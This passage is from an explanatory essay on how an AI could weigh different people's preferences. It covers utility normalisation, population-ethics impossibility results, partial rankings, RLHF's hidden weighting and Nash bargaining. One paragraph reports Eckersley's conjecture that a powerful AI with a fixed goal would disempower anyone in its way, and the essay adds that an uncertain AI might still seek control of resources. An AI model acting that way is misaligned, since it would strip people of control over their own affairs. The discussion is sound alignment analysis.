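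They measure the strength of a preference by chances of the person's best outcome. Ann found her present job as good as a 70% chance of the job in Lisbon, so her preference for Lisbon over her present job has a strength of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

On their 0-to-1 scales, Uma puts Y at 1/3 and Z at 1, while Victor puts Y at 1 and Z at 1/2. We can apply the argument to them by comparing Y with a gamble G that gives Z with probability 8/9 and X otherwise.

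1. Uma values G at 8/9, which is 5/9 more than Y.
2. Victor values G at 4/9, which is 5/9 less than Y.
3. Their preferences are opposed and equally strong, so the AI must be indifferent between Y and G.
4. In a weighted sum, that requires Uma's weight times 5/9 to equal Victor's weight times 5/9. Their weights are therefore equal.
5. Both of them prefer Z to X, so Z is better than G. It is therefore better than Y as well.

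In a larger population we repeat the first four steps for every pair of people.

The proof is sound, but the comparison between Uma and Victor enters at step 3, with the words "equally strong". Karni and Weymark call their measure of strength a normative judgement, and they note that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. They give three arguments, all of which they describe as contentious, for using this measure rather than, say, the square root of one person's strength and the cube of another's. A difference in probability is a natural measure, it keeps the calculations simple, and equally strong claims stay equally strong when we replace both options with mixtures of the two.

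None of these arguments favours the scale from 0 to 1 over any other rescaling of the same utility functions. If we measured strength in standard deviations, the same proof would give us variance normalisation. If we stipulated that one of Victor's units is as strong as three of Uma's, the proof would give Victor a weight of 3, and Y would win. Impartiality makes people equal on whatever scale the designer chooses, so the weights depend on how the designer defines strength.

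### Starting from poverty

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber derive a different normalisation in *Fair Utilitarianism*. They assume a poverty line and a single good to distribute, such as income. Their first condition is that anyone below the line has a stronger claim to an extra dollar than anyone above it.

This fixes the weights. If two people have incomes just on either side of the poverty line, an extra dollar must be worth more to the one below it. As both incomes approach the line, this can hold whichever of them is below only if a dollar at the line is worth the same to each. So the rule scales everyone's utility function so that an extra dollar at the poverty line adds the same amount of utility for each person.

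Suppose monthly incomes can range from $0 to $10,000 and the poverty line is $400. Nora dislikes risk, and her utility grows with the square root of her income. Karl hardly minds risk, so each dollar is worth almost as much to him as the last. Nora's income is $1,600 and Karl's is $100.

| Value of one more dollar | To Nora | To Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | **0.000125** | 0.0001 |
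| Equal value at the poverty line | 0.5 | **1** |

Nora's income is four times the poverty line, and Karl's is a quarter of it. Under relative utilitarianism the AI gives the next dollar to Nora, while under the other rule it gives the dollar to Karl.

Calibration on a dollar favoured Henry over Rosa because it compared a dollar at their present wealth, whereas this rule compares a dollar at the same income for both. Since their utility functions are the same, they get equal weights, and an AI free to divide their money would give them $500,500 each.

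The argument about priority works only if everyone dislikes risk at least slightly. *Fair Utilitarianism* has a second argument, about adding people to a population, that doesn't need this assumption. Range normalisation rates Nora's life above Karl's at every income between the two extremes. At $2,500, she scores 0.5 and he scores 0.25, so an AI that could add one person at that income should add someone like Nora. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this strange because they regard aversion to risk as a burden. If we also set everyone's utility at the poverty line to the same number, the more cautious person scores lower at every other income.

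Both arguments rest on comparisons between people, which Fleurbaey and Zuber defend as moral judgements about fairness. This is reasonable for dividing income but works less well for an AI that has to weigh everything people want, because someone who cares little about money even at the poverty line, such as Tomasik's fasting monk, would again get far too much weight.

### Has the choice only moved?

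A sceptic can say that the designers used to choose weights and now choose conditions, and that nothing else has changed.

Different lists lead to different rules. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also uses a scale from 0 to 1, but sets it by the *Pareto frontier*, the options that we can't improve for anyone without making someone else worse off. For Uma and Victor, the frontier runs from Y to Z. Each has their favorite of the two at 1 and the other at 0, so Y and Z tie. They still tie if we remove X or replace it with Q, the state that Uma dreaded. Under relative utilitarianism, Z wins when X is available and Y wins when Q replaces it. Independence is the only condition in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that no measure based on relative utilitarianism can satisfy, so a designer's view of that one condition affects who wins.

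*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions another way to weaken independence, proposed by Saari and Maskin, which lets the comparison of two options depend on how many others are ranked between them. This suits votes that award points for position and ignore how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

Some attractive lists are inconsistent. Börgers and Choo cite a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which shows that no rule for combining preferences among gambles can be anonymous, respect unanimity and be continuous all at once. Continuity means that small changes in what people want never make the AI's preferences jump. Relative utilitarianism is not continuous. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0.51 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.495 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.005 and 1, so the AI prefers the middle option. If we move the two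 middle values towards 0.5, the AI keeps this preference however small the lead becomes, but when both values reach 0.5 it finds all three options equally good. This jump does little harm, because the options were almost equally good by then, but accepting it for that reason means judging that continuity matters less than anonymity. Designers with an inconsistent list will need to make many such judgements.

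Even so, moving the choice from weights to desiderata can make it easier. The only visible difference between giving Victor a weight of 1.9 and giving him 2.1 is whether he gets Y, so everyone will choose according to which state they want. But if we ask whether a duplicate option should affect the result, hardly anyone can tell whom the answer will favour, so people can consider the question on its merits. This works best before the AI knows what its options are. Once Victor can calculate which desiderata would get him Y, he will have a reason to prefer them. Some desiderata, such as priority for people below the poverty line, also have obvious beneficiaries from the start.

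Designers also have far fewer choices to make with a list of desiderata than if they set a weight for each person separately. A general condition applies to everybody, so we can test it on invented cases, as the commenter did by imagining someone who longs for an odd number of stars.

Several lists of desiderata lead to the same rule, relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens started from Arrow's work, and Karni and Weymark from Harsanyi's. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) starts from bargaining theory, where Nash required that the chosen option stay chosen when other options are removed. The paper finds that this requirement can't be combined with its other conditions, replaces it with a weaker one, and also arrives at relative utilitarianism. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because economists often start with a rule and search for conditions that single it out.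 *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* describes three earlier derivations as attempts to find the weakest conditions that do this, and Karni and Weymark say that deriving relative utilitarianism was their objective.

### Eckersley's case against complete rankings

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley concludes, more radically, that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every outcome. He considers two measures that governments already use. One puts a price on a statistical life, based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and the other counts years of life adjusted for their quality. He thinks impossibility theorems show that both measures fail, as does any AI that adopts them.

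He does not mean Arrow's theorem, some of whose assumptions he thinks may not apply to AI systems. His theorems come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions that most people find plausible. We can see the conflict by moving through four populations:

1. Start with a million people, all with excellent lives at a welfare of 100.
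2. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. Everyone already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Give everybody 2 instead. If the number of added people is large enough, a condition against inequality makes this at least as good.
4. Give everybody 3. This is better still, since everyone gains.

The last of the four conditions requires that some population with excellent lives be at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one of these excellent populations, it is at least as good as the fourth, and the ranking is circular.

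A sum of satisfied preferences avoids the circle by rejecting this last condition, since enough slightly satisfied people will outweigh the million. Learning the goal from human feedback doesn't help, as Eckersley points out, because if the result is a complete ranking, it also breaks one of the four conditions. This conflict between the conditions is a serious problem for an AI that can create people, but it doesn't apply to Uma and Victor, because their world has a fixed population. The argument therefore doesn't show that every weighting of existing people is unacceptable.

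Eckersley suggests building the uncertainty into the AI's objective. In one version, the AI can treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it. In the other version, the AI assigns each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with n + 1 steps, that lower bound is 1/(n + 1).

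A designer could likewise give each possible weight a probability. But this brings back Mennen's problem about one person with uncertain preferences. If one of Victor's units is equally likely to be worth one or five of Uma's, Y is better on average in Uma's units, but Z is better on average in Victor's.

An AI can avoid averages by choosing whatever is most likely to be better, but then its preferences may be circular, as majority votes can be. Under a more cautious rule of Eckersley's, the AI takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next one by a sufficient margin, and otherwise asks a human.

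Part of his motive is safety. He conjectures, without proof, that a powerful AI with a fixed, open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower everyone who might get in its way, and that one with an uncertain goal will leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim is doubtful, because an AI that doesn't know which of ten goals is right may seek control over resources so that it can pursue whichever one turns out to be right.

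### What a range of weights can settle

Designers can also accept that their conditions won't fix the weights and ask how much the conditions still settle. Sen called this *partial comparability*. As with the incomplete rankings discussed earlier, one option counts as better than another only if it ranks higher at every weight in a range.

In the example with X, Y and Z, any range of weights for Victor that stays below 2 leads to Z. Range normalisation, variance normalisation and Armstrong's other rules all give him a weight between 1.33 and 1.67, so a designer can choose Z without deciding between them. A range from 1 to 3 leaves the choice between Y and Z open.

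Rough limits on the weights can settle more cases in a large population. Suppose a policy gives 100 people one unit each on their own scales and takes one unit each from 20 others, and that every person's weight lies between 1 and 3. The gains are worth at least 100 and the losses at most 60, so the policy is an improvement. If 40 people lose, the losses could be worth up to 120, and the limits no longer settle whether the policy is an improvement. When each person affected gains or loses one unit, the AI can decide whenever one side outnumbers the other by more than three to one.

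In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) reach a similar position by considering governance. They distinguish an AI that serves its operator from one that serves society, and they doubt that society has preferences about everything. But people agree about many of the most important choices. These agreements give a partial ranking, and Korinek and Balwit call an AI socially aligned if it never contradicts that ranking. Larger groups agree on less, so an AI for all of humanity would have less guidance than one for a town.

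They would extend the ranking by accepting near-universal agreement in place of unanimity. This works for simple cases, such as a general agreement to save lives, but even a very high threshold can produce circular preferences. Suppose eleven people rank eleven options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Ten of the eleven people, or 91%, prefer the first option to the second, a different ten prefer the second to the third, and so on, until ten prefer the eleventh to the first.

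Near-universal agreement also doesn't measure how much the remaining few would lose. Korinek and Balwit see rights as one way societies express partial preferences, because a right settles certain questions and leaves people free to differ about the rest. A right to stay in one's house would protect Uma from the road that saves Victor two minutes a day, however many drivers wanted it.

Where society remains divided, they suggest leaving the choice to the operator if people agree that the operator should be free to make it, as when a company designs a product. Where any choice will be contentious, they suggest that governance should establish what society prefers. Eckersley's suggestions for an AI that can't rank its options include doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal.

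Doing nothing can leave everyone worse off in expectation. In the earlier example, the AI chose (1, 1) over both (0, 4) and (4, 0), so Uma and Victor could each expect 1 when they could have expected 2. Suppose the designers know only that neither person's unit is worth more than four of the other's. That doesn't settle either choice, so if (1, 1) is what happens when the AI does nothing, an AI that waits for a settled answer produces the same bad result.

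So an AI that faces many open choices should settle on one set of weights within the permitted range and use it every time, rather than treat each choice separately. This guarantees that no other policy would have been better for everyone. Somebody still has to pick the set, and the choice will favour some people over others. But the conditions have already excluded the worst sets, and a legislature or an agreed lottery could choose among the rest.

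### Preferences about aggregation

People also have preferences about how an AI should combine their preferences, and a preference utilitarian would like to use these to finish choosing the weights. This works where everyone agrees. If all eight billion people prefer a rule under which copies don't count, the AI can tell that they do without weighting anyone's preferences.

Suppose instead that Uma thinks one of Victor's units should count as one of hers, while Victor thinks it should count as three. The AI could start with a weight of 1 for each of them and average their opinions, which gives Victor a weight of 2. It then averages again, giving his opinion twice as much weight as hers, and repeats this with each new weight. Victor's weight settles at about 2.41, and Y wins.

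But the AI could just as well have averaged their opinions about how many of Victor's units one of Uma's is worth. Uma's answer is still one, and Victor's becomes a third. The same process then settles at a weight of about 1.73 for Victor, and Z wins. Both procedures treat the two opinions alike, so the outcome depends on which unit somebody chose for the averaging.

Armstrong has looked at a similar problem within one person, whose preferences conflict with one another and with that person's views about how to resolve the conflict. He starts with a default method, such as a sum weighted by intensity, and lets strongly held preferences about the method change it. He grants that the default is partly arbitrary, as is the strength at which a preference should start to change it. He accepts this because he wants an adequate result and doesn't believe a uniquely best one exists. With the resources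 of many galaxies to share, he expects most conflicts to allow a good compromise in any case.

That hope is reasonable where people want different things and there is plenty for everyone. It is less reasonable where they want incompatible things, such as different laws for the same country. It also depends on what people believe about aggregation. A man may sincerely hold that members of his own caste should count double, and a preference utilitarian can't dismiss this view as a mistake, because it is one of the man's preferences. If the AI gives it weight, a large enough caste can increase its own weight by preferring to count for more. If the AI applies anonymity and ignores the preference, it is following a condition that its designers chose without asking him.

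## How are people's preferences weighted in training today's AI systems?

Developers already train chatbots on many people's preferences, and nobody has to state a weight to do it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described it as the main way leading companies align language models with human values. It has three steps:

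1. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater says which is better. Many raters do this for many questions.
2. The developer pools the comparisons and fits a *reward model* to them. This is a second program, which gives every answer a single score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

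The reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first. If the first answer's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%. The developer adjusts the scores until the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit puts A's score 0.41 above B's.

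Step 3 can turn a small lead into near-certainty. In the ideal case that Halpern and Micha analyse in their June 2026 survey, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. A language model that at first wrote A and B equally often will write A 60% of the time when k is 1 and 98% when k is 10.

The formula assumes that each answer has one true score, which raters judge with some error. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, fitting the formula treats the 40 choices of B as errors, although those people may have different preferences.

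### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a common medicine. The chatbot can give a short answer or a longer one with a warning about pregnancy. Sixty people find the warning slightly tedious, and forty badly want it. We assume for now that their utilities share a common scale.

| | Short answer | Answer with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
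| Each of the 40 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 37 | **63** |

The sum favours the warning by a wide margin. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. A gap of 0.1 for one of the 60 then counts as much as a gap of 0.8 for one of the 40. In effect, each of the 60 has eight times the weight of each of the 40, a ratio no designer chose.

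Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a similar example. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, and most of its customers are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

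A better way of fitting the scores would not solve this. If the 60 felt strongly and the 40 felt mildly, everyone would make the same choices, but the short answer would have the higher sum. No training method can get both cases right from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility.

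Raters' inconsistency can help. People choose less reliably between answers they find nearly equal, so their wavering carries some information about strength. We can model this by giving each person a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

of choosing the answer they prefer, where the gap is the difference between their two utilities and β (beta) measures how reliably they choose. With β = 5, each of the 60 picks the short answer only 62% of the time, while each of the 40 picks the warning 98% of the time. The warning then wins 62% of all comparisons. Once β rises above about 16, the short answer wins again, so more careful raters can make the outcome worse.

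This correction works only if everyone has the same β. A person's choices depend on β times the gap, so someone with mild preferences who answers carefully can make the same choices as someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly. If β is 40 for the 60 people and 5 for the others, both groups pick their favourite 98% of the time, and the short answer wins about 60% of the comparisons. Differences in β therefore create the same rescaling problem as the arbitrary unit did.

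Even when raters share the same β, their pooled choices don't reveal how strongly they prefer one answer on average. Suppose two raters have β = 1, and their pooled choices favour A 60% of the time. Each may prefer A by 0.41, or one may prefer A by 10 while the other prefers B by 1.39. Both cases produce the same 60%, but A's average lead is 0.41 in the first and 4.3 in the second. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with two such raters and two answers, any method's estimate of the average can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

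### Who answers, and how often

The developer decides whom to ask before anyone compares two answers. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual sources of raters, such as the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork and the data company Scale AI. People who aren't recruited have zero weight unless their preferences happen to resemble a rater's. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

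A rater's influence grows with the number of comparisons they make. If ten people make 500 comparisons each and ninety people make 10 each, the ten supply about 85% of the data. A developer could weight the data so that each person counted equally, but simply pooling it doesn't do that.

Raters also answer the question the developer asks, such as which response is more helpful or less harmful. A rater may judge the warning more helpful but still prefer not to read it. A preference utilitarian wants to know what people want, and a judgement about helpfulness is only indirect evidence of that.

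Halpern and Micha report that the developers of many prominent systems reduce raters' answers about each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the scores, so a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. The result resembles the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which pairs are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that RLHF ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against answers drawn at random from the pool.

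The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against the pool must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same pool, and therefore a higher actual one. Halpern and Micha trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

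RLHF puts people on a common scale. If people choose consistently, an answer's Borda score is the average, across people, of the share of answers each person likes less than that one. The score replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's position in their ranking, and it counts everyone equally. This is a normalisation rule whose scale depends on the pool of answers.

Suppose we add a third answer to the two about the medicine. It might be a badly written version of the warning, which the 60 rank last and the 40 rank second, or a badly written version of the short answer, which the 60 rank second and the 40 rank last.

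| Share of comparisons won | Short answer | Answer with warning | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third answer is a worse warning | 60% | **70%** | 20% |
| Third answer is a worse short answer | **80%** | 40% | 30% |

The winner depends on which inferior answer is added to the original two, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. It also depends on how often the added answer is drawn for comparison. If the worse warning makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, and the other two are equally common, the short answer wins after all. Whoever generates the pairs is therefore weighting people's preferences, probably without knowing it.

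In the table's first row, the short answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40% but still loses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a failure that RLHF inherits from Borda. A preference utilitarian may be less troubled because the warning has the higher sum, but the warning won only because of which other answers were included in the comparison.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 raters falsely claim to prefer the badly written warning to the good one, the good warning's share falls from 70% to 40%, and the short answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

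They also tried to show the disagreement by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Their data mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. When they scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring answers this way makes the AI avoid those that some raters strongly reject. It would favour the warning in our example, but it would also give something like a veto to anyone with a strong enough objection.

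Replacing Borda means choosing among other voting rules. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

### Unanimity and majorities

In 2024, researchers began to test RLHF against the kind of conditions that economists since Arrow have used to judge voting rules. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score an answer by multiplying each of its features by a number and adding the results. Training can change only those numbers. Because the score is computed from features, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

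They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit then violates the Pareto condition in some cases, as do many similar methods. Even when every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model can give the preferred answer the lower score. This wouldn't happen if each answer's score could be set independently, but here all the scores depend on the same few parameters. The fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong because the parameters that do so predict many other comparisons better. Real raters rarely all agree, but a method that can override unanimity could plausibly mishandle large majorities too.

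The fit also fails a condition about majorities. Even when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a reward model of this kind could produce it, training may produce a different one.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality". As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of feature numbers could put there and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It never ranks an answer above another that everybody prefers. But because it counts majorities, the 60 mild preferences would still beat the 40 strong ones.

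A later proposal, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), also works with real preference data in which people compare only some of the answers. Its algorithm can still break the two conditions, but does so less often than the Bradley–Terry fit.

### Duplicated answers

Language models often write many versions of the same answer, which can change the winner of a Borda count. In the earlier pool of the short answer, the warning and the badly written warning, the warning won by 70% to 60%. Suppose we add three paraphrases of the short answer, and people are evenly split between its four versions. Each version then wins 54% of its comparisons and the warning wins 52%, so the short answer now wins because it was repeated.

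Procaccia and colleagues call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a near-duplicate answer barely changes any score, and they prove that standard RLHF is not. Their remedy weights each answer by how unusual it is. They picture all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Four paraphrases then split roughly the weight of one answer, and the warning wins again. In a test with one question and language models as raters, adding duplicates changed the ordinary scores much more than the weighted ones.

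Somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity. The answer with the warning might count as a near-duplicate of the short answer by one measure, because they differ by a single sentence, even though that sentence is what matters to a pregnant reader.

The method also protects only against copies of answers. If Dr. Evil's trillion uploads signed up as raters, each of their comparisons would count in full.

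### How far can training fall short?

If comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, a developer might still want to know how bad the result can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

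They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that people choose by the formula with β above, and that β is the same for all. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. We can see why in a population where β = 5. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the population evenly, so the comparisons contain no information about which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. With many answers to choose from, a method that has to guess will almost always miss it.

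*Nash learning from human feedback* is a training method that achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of scoring answers, it searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it chooses among them at random.

| β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
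| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column gives an upper bound on RLHF's distortion. The actual distortion may be lower, but for large β it is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. These figures leave out the penalty for drifting from the original language model. With that penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

In the case that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, raters compare nearly everything with a popular answer that the language model almost never writes, and the penalty keeps the model from starting to write it. We can illustrate this with β = 5. Suppose 97% of people value the popular answer at 1, answer P at 0.2 and answer Q at 0, while the other 3% value only Q, at 1. Q beats the popular answer 3.6% of the time and P beats it 3.2% of the time, so Q gets the higher score. The AI then writes Q, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead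 of P, which has 0.19. Nash learning avoids this because it compares P and Q directly.

A better guarantee doesn't mean a better result in every case. If people choose very reliably, a model trained with Nash learning always gives the short answer about the medicine, because 60% prefer it. It still does so after the badly written warning is added to the pool, whereas a model trained with RLHF would switch to the good warning.

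Measuring distortion requires assuming that different people's utilities can be compared on a common scale. Someone who rejects this assumption would say that distortion measures loss against a standard the researchers chose. The results are useful to anyone who accepts a common scale, because they show how much a developer can lose by never asking people how strong their preferences are.

Developers could collect more information from each person. Halpern and Micha describe models in which two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to learn how preferences are distributed across the population, provided those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, though some people with strong preferences respond slowly because they read slowly. Neither kind of evidence shows how to weigh one person's preferences against another's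 without a further assumption.

### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it could identify each person's group, it could give the 60 the short answer and the 40 the warning. The average utility would be 0.69, higher than the 0.63 from giving everyone the warning, and there would be no need to weight anyone's preferences.

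*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups within the population. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as young people and nurses do. The method uses one comparison per person to learn how to answer members of each combination of groups. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning offers only to the population as a whole. A group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in it has the same favourite.

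In their test, people had rated four coffees, and the researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings. They then used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

The method needs more data for small groups, and it guarantees nothing to a minority that the developer never names. It also helps only when different people can get different answers. An AI that decides about night flights still has to weigh Rosa's sleep against Henry's travel, because the same decision applies to both of them.

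### Rules that ignore the scale

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) looked for rules for such shared decisions that give the same result however we rescale anyone's utilities. Their AI chooses a policy, which is a plan for how to act in every situation. Because it can act at random, there are infinitely many policies, and they form a continuous space. The method measures what fraction of that space a person likes less than a given policy. That fraction depends only on how the person ranks the policies, so multiplying all their utilities by 1,000 doesn't change it.

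Suppose the AI's only decision is how often to give the short answer. Those who like it prefer a policy of giving it 70% of the time to 70% of all policies, and everyone else prefers that policy to 30% of them. Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules to this measure:

- A Borda count adds up everyone's fractions. It gives the short answer every time, because 60 people outnumber 40.
- The *max-quantile* rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. It gives each answer half the time, and would do so even if the groups were 99 and 1.

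They prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 37% of all policies, and that no higher percentage can be guaranteed in general. Many policies may satisfy the max-quantile rule, so they suggest choosing the qualifying policy with the highest total utility, which also satisfies the Pareto condition. This tie-break requires a common utility scale, and they use the familiar one from 0 to 1.

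In one experiment, an AI had to watch five warehouses but could check only one at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for accidents by a random factor. An AI that added up the penalties nearly ignored one of the five people. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for this method and 0.02 for another method, max-quantile.

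This is a convincing case against adding up numbers whose scales are accidental. But the researchers measured how well each person did on that person's own scale from 0 to 1. If the random factors had represented real differences in how much people cared, the plain sum would have correctly favoured those who cared more. The max-quantile rule can't account for such differences even when we know about them.

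### Which desiderata survive

| Training method | What it meets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a free score for each answer | The Pareto condition | Independence, resistance to duplicated answers and to misreporting |
| RLHF with scores based on features | Can score answers nobody has compared | The Pareto condition as well |
| Leximax Copeland | The Pareto condition, agreement with consistent majorities | Strength of preference |
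| RLHF weighted by similarity | Resistance to near-duplicate answers | Independence from the chosen measure of similarity |
| Nash learning | The best guarantee on average utility, resistance to exact duplicates | Resistance to near-duplicates |
| Max-quantile policy aggregation | Indifference to rescaling, the Pareto condition | Strength of preference, the size of each group |

Anonymity is harder to place in the table because the RLHF methods treat all comparisons alike, which treats people alike only if everyone has the chance to make the same number of comparisons. A better rule for combining the data does not help people who never supplied any.

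### Written principles

Developers can also replace many of the raters with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. The method's inventors said they chose the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues, who quote this remark, ask who should have a say in such a list and how to combine what those people want.

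Halpern and Micha make the same point about later versions of the method: the list of principles is itself made by combining people's preferences, and applying it takes discretion wherever two principles conflict. A principle favouring brevity supports the short answer about the medicine, while one favouring safety supports the warning. Whoever writes the list could add that a warning should stay in whenever a minority badly needs it. That would produce the better answer here, but they would first have to compare the minority's need with everybody else's inconvenience.

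## What could an AI do instead of summing preferences?

People who want different things often settle the matter by negotiating, without adding anything up. An AI could work out the deal they would reach and carry it out. The best-known rule for finding such a deal comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. The AI rules out anything that would leave someone worse off than that. From what remains, it picks whatever maximises the product of everyone's gains. For two people, the product is

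(u(x) − u(d)) × (v(x) − v(d))

where d is the disagreement point. No rescaling affects the result. If we add a constant to Victor's numbers, it cancels in the subtraction. If we multiply them by 1,000, the product becomes 1,000 times larger for every option, so the same option still wins.

### A deal between Uma and Victor

Suppose Uma and Victor get X if they can't agree. Uma values X, Y and Z at 0, 1 and 3, and Victor values them at 0, 2 and 1. The AI can also offer a lottery that gives Z with probability p and Y otherwise. Uma then gains 1 + 2p and Victor gains 2 − p, so the product is

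(1 + 2p) × (2 − p) = 2 + 3p − 2p²

which is largest when p is 0.75.

| | Uma's gain | Victor's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y for certain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% chance of Z | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% chance of Z | 2.5 | 1.25 | **3.125** |
| Z for certain | 3 | 1 | 3 |

This solution implies a weight. Raising the chance of Z by one percentage point would increase Uma's gain by 0.02 and reduce Victor's by 0.01. Each change is 0.8% of that person's gain, so the two cancel in the product. In a weighted sum they cancel only if one of Victor's units counts as much as two of Uma's. At that weight, Y, Z and every lottery between them score 5, so the sum doesn't favor a 75% chance over any other.

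The choice between them depends on the disagreement point. Suppose Victor has a fallback worth 1 to him, perhaps because he could get half of what he wants without Uma's help. His gain is now 1 − p, and the product of their gains is largest when the chance of Z is 25%.

| Without a deal | Uma gets | Victor gets | Chance of Z in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Victor has a better fallback | 0 | 1 | 25% |
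| Uma has a better fallback | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Q, the state Uma dreads | −3 | 0 | 0% |

The implied weight is 2 in every row, yet the outcome ranges from Y for certain to Z for certain. In the last row, Victor gets everything he wants because he can threaten Q, even though Q does nothing for him. An AI that used people's actual fallbacks as its disagreement point would therefore reward wealth, weapons and skill at intimidation. Its designers could stipulate a fairer disagreement point, but they would then be deciding whether Uma and Victor end up nearer to Y or to Z, as they were when they chose weights.

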